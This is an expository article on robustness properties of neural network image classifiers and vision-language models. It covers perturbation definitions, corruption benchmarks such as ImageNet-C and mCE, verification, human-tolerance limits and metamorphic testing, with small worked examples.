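# Robustness properties of neural networks under corrupted, naturally changed and adversarial inputs

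## Classifiers, perturbations and generic properties

A neural network is robust, in the ordinary sense, if changes that shouldn't matter don't affect its output. A robustness property makes this idea exact by specifying one or more inputs, a range of changes to them, and the condition the output must meet under those changes. Engineers mostly want such properties for classifiers, the networks that sort inputs into categories such as "pedestrian" and "cyclist". They worry about changes such as camera noise, JPEG compression, fog, failing light, and alterations designed to cause a mistake.

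In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that a leading image classifier labelled correctly and made it mislabel them by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces much of the field's interest in tiny perturbations to this result. The altered photographs often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different number of layers or different training images.

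### Scores, margins and distances

A trained classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the answer. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes the function as a graph of small operations. Many of these only multiply their inputs by constants and add up the results. Activation functions between them let the network represent more than straight lines. A very popular one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

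Networks in practical use can have millions of units, but two are enough to follow the definitions by hand. Take a network with inputs x1 and x2 and these units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

Let h2 be the score of class A and h1 the score of class B. At the reference input (1, 0.5), h1 is 0.5 and h2 is 1.5, so the classifier chooses A. The margin m is the score of the expected class minus the highest score of any other class. Here m = h2 − h1 = 1, and the classifier chooses A whenever m is positive. Some papers reverse the sign. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) subtracts the correct class's score from the highest score of any other class and counts an error when the result is zero or more, so a tie is a failure under either convention.

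A property must also specify how far an input may move. If (1, 0.5) becomes (1.3, 0.1), the first number changes by 0.3 and the second by 0.4. The l-infinity distance is the largest single change, 0.4. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. On an image, an l-infinity limit lets every pixel change by the full amount, while an l2 limit restricts the combined change, so one pixel may change a lot or many pixels a little. The epsilon-ball of an input is the set of all inputs within distance epsilon of it. When inputs have two numbers, as here, the ball is a square under l-infinity and a disc under l2. At (1.3, 0.1), the example network gives h1 = 1.2 and h2 = 1.4 and still classifies the input as A, but with a margin of only 0.2.

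### Why nobody writes the full specification

Proofs about ordinary software start from a specification. In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a short program computes factorials, which was possible because "factorial" has a mathematical definition to check the program against. Recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi has no such definition, which, as Albarghouthi points out, is why people use deep learning for these tasks.

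*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) shows why it is hard to define a pedestrian by rules. One rule might accept anything upright with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, all properly connected. Anything that meets this rule is very probably a pedestrian, but the rule excludes a one-armed person in a wheelchair whose head is behind a signpost. The rule "less than eight feet tall" covers nearly every pedestrian, but it also accepts every dustbin. Adding more rules has limited benefit because legs and torsos must still be found in an array of pixels, and "leg" is no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian".

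Training examples do not make up for a missing specification. *PCICF* (2025), a framework for classifying pedestrian crossings, takes a case from the vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 in which detection software ignores a skateboard because it moves faster than the walkers in the training data. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that each software component has complete safety requirements. Salay and Czarnecki weighted the standard's verification and testing methods by how strongly it recommends them, and found that only about half still apply without a specification, even when engineers can read and understand the implementation.

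A robustness property avoids this problem by leaving the concept undefined. We do not need to define "pedestrian" to require that a picture keep its label when its content moves one pixel to the right. Salay and Czarnecki call such a requirement an invariant, meaning a change g to the input such that F(g(I)) = F(I) for every input I, where F is the function that the network should compute. The property is generic in the sense that the same equation applies to cats, tumours and stop signs.

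The difficulty now lies in choosing g, because somebody has to know that the change preserves the correct answer, and enough fog will hide any pedestrian. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) use human decisions as the standard: a change that does not affect a human's decision should not affect the machine's. They ran recognition experiments on pictures of cars with about 2,000 participants and estimated how much frost, blur, noise and other corruptions people could tolerate. Their scale of visual change runs from 0, for no visible loss of quality, to 1. People tolerated frost up to 0.84 when the test was whether their answers stayed correct, and up to 0.91 when it was whether their answers stayed the same. Both figures are far beyond the nearly invisible changes that much of the earlier work had concentrated on.

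Generic properties are also weak on their own. A network that classifies every input as "pedestrian" satisfies every property that requires the output to stay the same, so anyone who relies on such a property also needs to measure ordinary accuracy.

### Who or what picks the change

Two questions sort the perturbations in the literature: which changes are allowed, and who or what picks among them?

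For an artificial corruption, a fixed procedure determines both which changes are allowed and which one is applied. A program adds noise or compresses the image at a set severity, regardless of the network under test. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, did this for 15 types of corruption at five severities each. Natural perturbations are changes that arise in use, and circumstances determine which ones occur. For example, the sun sets, a lens ices over, or a customer words a question differently. For an adversarial perturbation, an opponent, or a search program standing in for one, looks within a stated limit for a change that makes the network fail.

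That limit need not be a small distance. Gilmer and colleagues list what an attacker might be free to do, from making changes that no human could detect, to making any change that preserves the content, to submitting any input at all. Their example of an attacker who must preserve content is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers tolerate cropping and odd borders as long as they can follow the fight, so a tight limit on pixel changes would describe this attacker badly.

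Standards and surveys often distinguish only two kinds of robustness. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, report that the standard DIN SPEC 92001-2 divides robustness into adversarial and corruption robustness. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, similarly group sensor noise, compression and weather as "non-adversarial". Dividing by intent suits questions of security, but it hides the difference between a synthetic corruption and the real effect it imitates. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, warn that a detector may withstand synthetic "Gaussian blur" and still fail when the camera moves or the lens is out of focus, although a person would call all three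 images blurred.

Fog is the awkward case, because it turns up under every heading. Hendrycks and Dietterich draw theirs with the diamond-square algorithm, which generates random cloud-like textures, a new one for each photograph. The texture does not depend on how far away anything in the picture is. Real fog does. Koschmieder's law, a standard model of fog as a camera records it, gives the brightness of a pixel as

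I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d)

where J is the brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the lit fog, d the distance to the object and β the density of the fog. With β = 0.06 per metre, t is about 0.55 for an object 10 metres away. At 50 metres it is about 0.05, so only a twentieth of the object's contrast gets through.

Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, apply this law in a driving simulator and provide 666 scenes, each in clear air and at three fog densities. They use a simulator because researchers can record the density of real fog but cannot control it. Real fog also arrives mixed with changes in light and traffic, and usually there is no clear picture of the same scene. The simulated fog fits better among the natural perturbations than among the artificial corruptions, even though a fixed procedure generates it, because its allowed changes are meant to be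 those that fog would produce at each distance. A comparison with recorded fog could therefore show that the simulation is wrong, whereas a texture laid over a photograph has no such standard to meet.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) generated adversarial fog. They kept the diamond-square algorithm but optimised its parameters to push the classifier towards a chosen wrong class, instead of drawing them at random. The random versions of their new distortions, including fog, hardly affected classifiers, while the optimised versions produced confident errors. Optimising the snow made the flakes fainter, but these exposed more errors than heavy random snowfall did. A good score on random fog is therefore poor evidence of robustness to optimised fog, even when the same algorithm generates both.

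### The parts of a property

Every robustness property specifies a perturbation set (all the changed versions of an input that the property covers) and a condition on the output. In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) describe both from the attacker's perspective. The attacker looks for an input that is admissible (for example, an image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1), is close enough to the original, and changes the network's behaviour in the intended way. An input that meets all three constraints is a counterexample to the property.

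The output condition requires the network's answer either to stay correct or to stay the same. The two are equivalent if the network classifies the original input correctly; otherwise, an unchanged answer is still wrong. The second condition is weaker, but checking it requires no labels, so engineers can apply it to hours of driving footage that nobody has annotated.

A property also needs a quantifier, which fixes how much of the perturbation set must satisfy the condition. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, write three versions over one set. For a classifier h, an input x with correct label y, and a perturbation δ, they come to this:

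- **On average:** the expected loss (a number that grows as the answer gets worse) is low when δ is random.
- **With high probability:** the chance that h(x + δ) differs from y is at most a tolerance ρ, for example 0.01.
- **For all:** h(x + δ) = y for every δ in the set.

The example network shows how much the verdicts can differ. If each input can move by up to 0.6 from (1, 0.5), the possible inputs form a square, and class A loses exactly where x2 is zero or less. If all points in the square are equally likely, the margin averages about 0.96 and class A wins with probability 11/12, or about 92 per cent. The network does well on average and passes with a tolerance of 0.1. It fails the "for all" version because class A loses at points such as (1, −0.1), where the scores are h1 = 1.1 and h2 = 0.9.

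An average over many inputs can hide errors concentrated on a few of them. A classifier that gets 5 per cent of all perturbed images wrong might fail on each image under one perturbation in twenty, or on one image in twenty under every perturbation. If the tolerance is an error rate of 0.1 across each image's perturbations, every image passes in the first case, but one in twenty fails in the second.

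The order of the quantifiers also matters. Hendrycks and Dietterich define adversarial robustness as the lowest accuracy over the data that any small perturbation δ can cause. Read literally, this definition makes the adversary use the same δ for every image. Robey and colleagues let the adversary choose a new δ for each image, which is a harder standard to meet.

### Testing, estimating and proving

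Testing means running the network on particular members of the perturbation set. A single failure refutes a "for all" property, but a run without failures does not prove it. For example, ten random points from the square of half-width 0.6 will all fall in class A about 42 per cent of the time, even though the property is false for that square.

Statistical estimation also runs the network on samples, but it draws them independently from a stated distribution, so the results support a conclusion about points it did not draw. After 300 draws without an error, one can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of error is below 1 per cent. Wang and colleagues class both statistical estimation and formal proof as verification. This can mislead, because the 1 per cent bound applies to the stated distribution, and an adversary need not choose inputs from it.

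A proof covers every member of the set, including the infinitely many that remain untested. If the square's half-width is reduced to 0.4, x1 is at least 0.6 and x2 is at least 0.1. When x1 is at least as large as x2, both units pass their sums through and m = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which is at least 0.2. When x1 is smaller than x2, h1 is zero and m = x1 + x2, which is more than 1.2. The margin is positive everywhere in the square, so no opponent confined to it can succeed.

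Networks of useful size have far too many cases to check by hand, so programs called verifiers check them. Sidibomma and Samavi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, describe complete methods as those that always return a definite yes or no if given enough time. Incomplete methods save time by approximating the network's behaviour, but they can stop without finding either a proof or a counterexample.

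## Accuracy under artificial corruptions

The natural measure for artificial corruptions is how often the network still answers correctly after the damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich call this corruption robustness. For a classifier f and a list C of corruptions, it is

Σ p(c) · P( f(c(x)) = y ), summed over every corruption c in C

where p(c) is the probability of corruption c, and x is a random test image with correct label y. The measure averages over images and also over corruptions.

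Such an average can hide a corruption under which the network always fails, as the two-input network shows. Suppose C contains two corruptions at five severities each. Darkening subtracts 0.2 from both inputs at severity 1, 0.4 at severity 2, and so on up to 1.0. Fading multiplies both inputs by 0.85, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 or 0.25. Starting from (1, 0.5), darkening produces margins of 0.6, 0.2, −0.2, −0.5 and −0.5, so the network is right only at severities 1 and 2. Fading shrinks the margin but never changes its sign, so the network is right in 7 of the 10 cases overall. For a second input of class A, (1, 0.9), it is right in 9 of the 10 cases and fails only under darkening at severity 5. If all ten corruptions are equally likely, corruption robustness over these two inputs is 80 per cent. Under the worst corruption in C, darkening at severity 5, accuracy is zero.

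The average is the right measure if corruptions occur with probabilities p(c). Hendrycks and Dietterich intend p(c) to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world, but nobody knows those frequencies, and their benchmark gives every type equal weight, as if snow were as common as JPEG compression.

### ImageNet-C and the corruption error

The benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies its recipes to the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The 15 main types fall into four groups:

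- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

The 15 corruption types, at five severities each, give 75 corrupted copies of every photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved these copies as lightly compressed JPEGs, so even the "Gaussian noise" images have slight JPEG damage. Results can differ when researchers instead apply the corruptions in memory.

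Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, gets 88.6 per cent of images wrong under Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities, but only 56.5 per cent under changed brightness. To put the types on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors. If E(s, c) is a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

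CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. A relative version first subtracts the error on clean images from the error at each severity, for both the network being tested and AlexNet. It measures how much accuracy the network loses under corruption, compared with how much AlexNet loses.

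These choices can reorder networks. Take two invented models, P and Q, and a short benchmark with only two corruptions. All figures are percentages.

| | Clean error | Brightness error | Gaussian noise error | Mean corrupted error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 56.5 | 88.6 | 72.6 | 100 | 100 |
| P | 25 | 30 | 70 | 50 | 66.1 | 69.1 |
| Q | 40 | 42 | 56 | 49 | 68.8 | 25.4 |

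Q makes slightly fewer mistakes on corrupted images, but P has the better mCE. For P the calculation is (30/56.5 + 70/88.6)/2 = 0.661. A point of error under brightness raises mCE more than a point under noise because each error is divided by AlexNet's, which is lower under brightness. Q has a much better relative mCE, since corruption adds only 2 and 16 points to its errors. But Q gets 40 per cent of clean images wrong, so few people would choose it for its relative mCE, which is only useful alongside the clean error.

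### Flip probability

A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures the stability of a network's predictions rather than their correctness. Each sequence starts from a clean photograph and runs for more than 30 frames, in which the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time, tilts, brightens, or changes in one of seven other small ways. The flip probability is the fraction of consecutive frame pairs for which the network's prediction changes. Noisy frames have no natural order, so for noise, each frame's prediction is compared with the prediction for the clean frame.

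The example network classifies (1, 0.5) and its five darkened versions as A, A, A, B, B, B. The prediction flips in one of the five steps, or 20 per cent. If we compared each darkened version with the clean input, as we do for noise, the figure would be three in five, or 60 per cent.

ResNet-18, a fairly small network for its time, changed its answer at 15.6 per cent of steps when only the scale of the picture changed. Hendrycks and Dietterich also divide a network's flip rate for each kind of change by AlexNet's, then average the results over the ten kinds to get a mean flip rate.

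### From AlexNet to foundation models

The 2019 results, again in per cent, now serve mainly as history:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 | 43.2 |

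ResNet-50's mCE is almost a quarter lower than AlexNet's, but its relative mCE is slightly higher. ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes on corrupted images because it made fewer mistakes on all images. ResNeXt-101, a much larger network, improved on both measures. VGG-19 and ResNet-18 rank in opposite orders on mCE and on how often their predictions flip, so a network can be more accurate on corrupted images than another and still be less stable.

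Hendrycks and Dietterich found that applying a denoising filter to images before passing them to ResNet-50 raised the mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 82.1. They suggest that the filter removed fine detail from images that had little or no noise.

Better training has since lowered the errors considerably. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report an mCE of 66.5 for a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe, ten points lower than with standard training. ConvNeXt-Base, a newer design, reaches 53.6, or 50.7 with their method added. AlexNet's error averages about 79 per cent over the 15 corruption types, so at an mCE of 50.7 ConvNeXt-Base still misclassifies roughly 40 per cent of corrupted images, compared with 17 per cent of clean ones.

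Many applications now put a small classifier on top of a foundation model instead of training a classifier from scratch. The foundation model turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested four foundation models from OpenAI's CLIP family and two from Meta's DINOv2 under nine common edits, including JPEG compression, contrast changes and blur. For each image and edit, they varied the edit's strength, computed all the embeddings, and found the radius of the smallest ball that encloses them. A radius of 0 means the edit has no effect on the embedding, and 1 is the largest possible value.

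Accuracy falls roughly linearly as the radius grows, so the radius predicts accuracy fairly well without requiring labels. But like the flip probability, the radius measures only stability.

The corruptions lowered accuracy moderately. A CLIP model that classified ImageNet pictures by matching them to text labels fell from 68.4 per cent to 59.0 under glass blur, the most damaging corruption, and to 67.3 under contrast changes. A DINOv2 model with a trained classifier on top started at 86.6 per cent and fell no lower than 82.2. These results don't allow a clean comparison of the two model families, because only the DINOv2 system had learned from labelled ImageNet pictures. On photographs of food, frost lowered the accuracy of the same CLIP and DINOv2 models by 12.7 and 9.1 percentage points respectively.

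### Vision-language models

Vision-language models receive a picture and a question, and answer in text. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 of them under 133 settings: 42 corruptions at three severities each, plus seven changes without severity levels, such as turning the picture upside down. They used 869 questions from MMBench, where the answer depends heavily on the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which involves more specialist reasoning. They also asked every question without a picture. They report the accuracy lost to each corruption as a share of the "visual gain", the difference between accuracy with a clean picture and accuracy without one.

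A model with a small average loss across corruptions can still fail badly on one of them. Qwen3-VL-30B answers 90.7 per cent of the MMBench questions correctly with clean pictures and 43.0 per cent without pictures. The average corruption removes 3.5 per cent of that gain, or about 1.7 points of accuracy, but the worst removes 29.4 points. All nine models in the main comparison show this pattern, with worst drops between 26 and 34 points. The largest losses came from resampling and geometric distortion. A product may resample every picture before the model sees it, and it would then get the worst case every time.

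On MMMU-Pro, one small model scored on average about half a point higher on corrupted images than on clean ones. That is a difference of two or three questions, which is too small to be meaningful.

A corruption's severity was a poor guide to how much it lowered accuracy. Mild glass blur lowered MMBench accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while a severe loss of brightness lowered it by 1.6. Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy more than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at their highest severity, and inverting the colours lowered it by 10.1 points. I would discount those last two results somewhat, because Saxena and colleagues kept the original answers even though these changes can make them wrong. An inverted picture of a red car no longer shows a red car, and "above" becomes "below" in a picture turned upside down. Some of the "errors" may therefore be correct descriptions of the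 changed picture.

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tracked how individual answers changed under corruption. They tested 13 models under 19 corruptions at five severities, and accuracy fell by 4.0 to 11.5 points. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy on clean pictures and also the largest drop. Across all models, 12.0 per cent of answers went from right to wrong and 4.8 per cent from wrong to right, a net loss of about 7 points. Sui and colleagues regard most of the gains as instability rather than improvement. The drops are probably larger than a typical user would see, because the team chose its 849 questions from a pool of 4,000 partly by how much three small models' answers varied under corruption.

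Accuracy does not always fall as a corruption gets more severe. In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), an unadapted model's accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, rose from 56.8 to 58.6 to 60.5 per cent as overexposure went from severity 1 to severity 3. Some of this rise may be chance, but it is a reason not to test only the highest severity and assume that the milder ones are safe.

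A model's size doesn't reliably predict its robustness either. In Liu and colleagues' tests, larger CLIP models were generally less stable than smaller ones, but the larger DINOv2 model was more stable. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) blurred 100 pictures for which two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 500 million, had both given correct answers. Each model then got three wrong, but 100 pictures are too few to rule out a real difference between them.

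Both large vision-language benchmarks cover only models with downloadable weights. Sui and colleagues also needed the model's score for every answer option, which commercial services do not always provide. The results therefore do not show how well the strongest commercial models perform under the same corruptions.

### Training against the list

Training on a fixed list of corruptions is the easiest way to do well on it. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this and want researchers to state whether they have done it. They allow ordinary data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and supply four extra corruptions for tuning.

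Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that leaving the test corruptions out of training does not ensure that the training images look nothing like them. They trained networks on small pictures with various augmentations, excluding motion blur, and then tested them on motion blur. Geometric augmentations helped a great deal, while colour changes did not help. The geometric augmentations helped because the training procedure overlaid several altered copies of a picture, and a few shifted copies on top of each other look like motion blur.

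To measure this kind of similarity, they recorded how each alteration shifts a network's internal features, averaged over 100 images, and took the distance between each corruption and the nearest of 100,000 sampled augmentations. For 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error. A few similar training examples were enough to keep the error low. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until impulse noise had almost disappeared from the mixture.

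If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new types, kept the ten least like ImageNet-C, and set the severities so that a normally trained ResNet-50 did about equally badly on both sets. The result is ImageNet-C-bar. These are plain error rates in per cent, without division by AlexNet's:

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
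|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, cuts the error by 8.8 points on the familiar list of corruptions but by only 1.1 on the new list, so nearly all of its apparent robustness was specific to the familiar list.

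Five networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline on the new corruptions, which suggests that these corruptions are not simply harder. One of the five, a vision transformer, went from 44.5 per cent error to 41.1. Broad augmentation methods also keep part of their benefit, with DeepAugment and AugMix together retaining 9.4 points of a 17.1-point gain. However, results on the new set still depend on which corruptions it includes. Without two of its ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3 and 57.2 per cent, against 57.4 for standard training. Mintun and colleagues recommend holding back a set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test, just as researchers hold back test images. The four extra types supplied with ImageNet-C are too similar to the main 15 to serve this purpose.

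Recent methods show the same gap. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, add computer-generated pictures to the training set and repaint many images in the styles of paintings, so that the network has to rely more on shapes than on textures. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, their best network gets 97.0 per cent of clean images right, 93.5 per cent under the 15 standard corruptions and 88.4 per cent under the dissimilar ones. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes, the method raises accuracy from 24.7 to 49.3 per cent on the standard corruptions and from 31.0 to 44.7 per cent on the dissimilar ones, so the dissimilar set, which was the easier of the two without the method, becomes the harder. The gain of almost 14 points on the dissimilar corruptions is still substantial, and accuracy on clean images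 also rises. The repainting makes each pass through the training data take about 2.6 times as long.

Yang and colleagues instead modify the network's first-stage filters. Early in training, their method finds the filters whose output changes least when an image is corrupted and replaces the others with flipped, transposed or shuffled copies of these. For a ResNet-50 with standard training, this lowers the mCE on both ImageNet-C (76.7 to 72.4) and ImageNet-C-bar (79.4 to 78.2), but accuracy on clean images drops by 1.2 points. When the method is combined with AugMix, the mCE falls from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but rises from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C-bar, an increase that testing only on the standard benchmark, ImageNet-C, would not reveal.

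It is hard to tell which corruptions were absent from a foundation model's training data. CLIP, for example, was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, which almost certainly include compressed, blurred and noisy pictures.

### Images too damaged to recognise

Another objection is that the mCE counts a wrong label as a failure of robustness even if the image no longer shows its object, when it shouldn't. This could happen at severity 5, the top of the scale, since Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their corruptions as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing".

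Images too corrupted to recognize matter less for ranking networks than for interpreting their absolute scores. All networks are tested on the same images, so an unrecognizable image adds about the same error to each. But the absolute mean corruption error (mCE) is hard to interpret because nobody knows what the best possible classifier would score. Reporting error separately for each severity helps, and experiments on how much corruption people can tolerate can show what maximum severity to test.

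The objection is also weak against failures on mild corruptions. At the lowest severity in the tests by Saxena and colleagues, between 64 and 91 per cent of corruptions lowered a model's MMBench score by at most one point, but the worst corruption lowered it by between 6.1 and 10.8 points, depending on the model.

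## Stability under natural perturbations

Natural perturbations have no built-in upper limit. Dusk, for example, can deepen until nobody could find a pedestrian in the image. A robustness property for such changes must therefore specify how large they can become before the network is allowed to change its answer. Hu and colleagues use human decisions as the standard and set the limit where human performance starts to decline. They call the changes up to that point the human-tolerated range.

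### Measuring change as people see it

The settings of an image-editing program are a poor scale for this purpose. Brightening a dark picture makes its objects easier to see, while brightening an already bright one by the same amount hides them. Hu and colleagues measure the effect on the picture instead. For an original x and a changed version x′, they define the visual change as

Δv(x, x′) = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture, and 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise

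Visual Information Fidelity (VIF) measures image quality. It is 1 for a perfect copy and falls towards 0 as visible information disappears. Another measure, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, determines whether a change is visible. VIF suits noise, blur, and changes in light or colour, but not geometric changes such as a moved camera.

In car-recognition experiments, the team showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose between "car" and "not car". They tested eight transformations: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, colour jitter, shifts in the red, green and blue channels, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise. For each one, they made 1,000 pairs of original and changed pictures and collected five judgements of every picture. They then sorted the pairs by the amount of visual change and looked for the point where people did significantly worse than on the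 originals. The same procedure works for JPEG compression and Gaussian noise, although these are artificial corruptions.

Every transformation gets two limits. People's accuracy starts to fall at t_c, and their answers start to change at t_p. Some of the results were:

| Transformation | Pictures | t_c | t_p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | ImageNet | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Frost | CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
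| Defocus blur | ImageNet | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Contrast | ImageNet | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | ImageNet | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People tolerated much less frost on the small, blurry images of CIFAR-10, so a limit measured on one kind of image does not apply to another. As contrast changed, people began giving different answers long before their accuracy fell, which can happen when new mistakes and new correct answers cancel out.

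### Right answers and unchanged answers

Hu and colleagues attach a requirement to each limit. For a classifier f and correct label y, correctness-preservation is

P( f(x′) = y, given Δv ≤ t_c ) ≥ P( f(x) = y )

so accuracy on the changed pictures must be at least as high as on the originals. Prediction-preservation is

P( f(x′) = f(x), given Δv ≤ t_p ) ≥ P( f(x′) = f(x), given Δv ≤ ε )

where ε is a very small visual change. The right-hand side is there because a network always agrees with itself on an unchanged picture, and 100 per cent agreement would be an unreasonable target. Correctness-preservation needs labels and prediction-preservation does not.

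Labels help detect a consistently wrong classifier only if evaluators also set a minimum accuracy. Suppose the correct class for both (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) is A. The example network classifies the first input correctly, but for the second it gives h1 = 1.5 and h2 = 0.5 and wrongly chooses B. Fading never changes the network's answer, so it stays wrong about (1, −0.5) at every strength. Prediction-preservation therefore holds perfectly, and correctness-preservation also holds because accuracy is 50 per cent before and after fading. If the minimum accuracy is 95 per cent, the network fails on correctness even though its predictions are perfectly stable.

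Even without a minimum, correctness-preservation can hold while prediction-preservation fails. Suppose that reversing the sign of x2 preserves the correct class, much as a mirrored car is still a car. The reversal turns each of the two inputs into the other, so the network now gets the first wrong and the second right. Accuracy is still 50 per cent, but every answer has changed. Prediction-preservation can also hold while correctness-preservation fails. If barely visible changes alter 5 per cent of a network's answers and frost also alters 5 per cent, prediction-preservation holds, but accuracy falls by 5 points if all the answers that frost altered had been right.

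Hu and colleagues checked 13 models, six on ImageNet and seven on CIFAR-10, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. A model passes only if the data rule out a shortfall, so failing does not prove that there is one. For example, ResNet-50's accuracy under Gaussian noise was 0.45 points lower in the tolerated range than on the original images, but the standard error was 0.61 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

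The shortfalls on CIFAR-10 were larger. The RLAT model correctly classified 99.4 per cent of the original pictures and 95.5 per cent of the contrast-changed pictures in the standard benchmark, but only 91.3 per cent of those in the human-tolerated range. Tests limited to nearly invisible changes would miss most of this range, and even ImageNet-C does not cover the full range of frost, defocus blur and Gaussian noise that people tolerate. Under JPEG compression, one model ranked second of seven for accuracy, both on the benchmark and in the tolerated range, but last for prediction-preservation, keeping 93.7 per cent of its answers against a target of 99.9 per cent.

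### Whether people are the right limit

A limit based on human performance makes the most sense for tasks that machines take over from people, such as driving. The main difficulty is that the limit depends on which people are tested and how long they are allowed to look at each input.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 7,718 participants, 14 corruptions and 16 categories. They dropped the cut-off and plotted accuracy and consistency over the whole range of visual change from 0 to 1. Their main index is

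1 − (average human lead over the model) / (average human performance)

where the lead counts as zero wherever the model is ahead. If people average 80 per cent over the whole range and their lead averages 4 points, the index is 0.95. A model cannot make up for a weakness at one level with a strength at another. No model matched people throughout the range on both accuracy and consistency, including a large DINOv2 model that then led the ImageNet-C rankings, although a few models were slightly ahead at particular levels.

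A year later, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *LAION-C*. They designed six distortions strange enough to be rare even in training sets gathered from the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it in stickers. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 people, who together made 11,400 judgements in a darkened laboratory. The participants had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture, more than twelve times as long as in the studies by Hu, Shen and their colleagues, so haste does not explain the result.

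The best networks can therefore stay accurate on at least some distortions that are too severe for people, so human performance is more suitable as a minimum standard than as an excuse for errors. If a network could have detected a cyclist in thick fog, the fact that a person would have missed the cyclist too is a weak defence. The 200-millisecond viewing limit also gives networks an advantage. It makes the comparison fair by restricting the brain's slower feedback processing, which many networks lack, but a driver often gets a longer look. A requirement based on such short glimpses may excuse mistakes that an attentive driver would not make.

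### Known relations in place of labels

Metamorphic testing also works on unlabelled footage. It checks a known relation between two outputs instead of comparing one output with a label. For a network that steers a car, a test could run as follows:

1. Take an unlabelled frame and run the network on it. Suppose it steers 4 degrees to the left.
2. Alter the frame in a way whose effect on the correct answer is known. Dimming the light should have no effect, while mirroring the picture of an empty road should reverse the direction.
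3. Run the network on the altered frame.
4. Compare the two outputs. The dimmed frame should give roughly 4 degrees left, say to within 1 degree, and the mirrored frame roughly 4 degrees right.

If the original frame gives 4 degrees left and the dimmed frame gives 9, at least one output is wrong, though the test does not show which. If both frames give 4 degrees left, both outputs may still be wrong.

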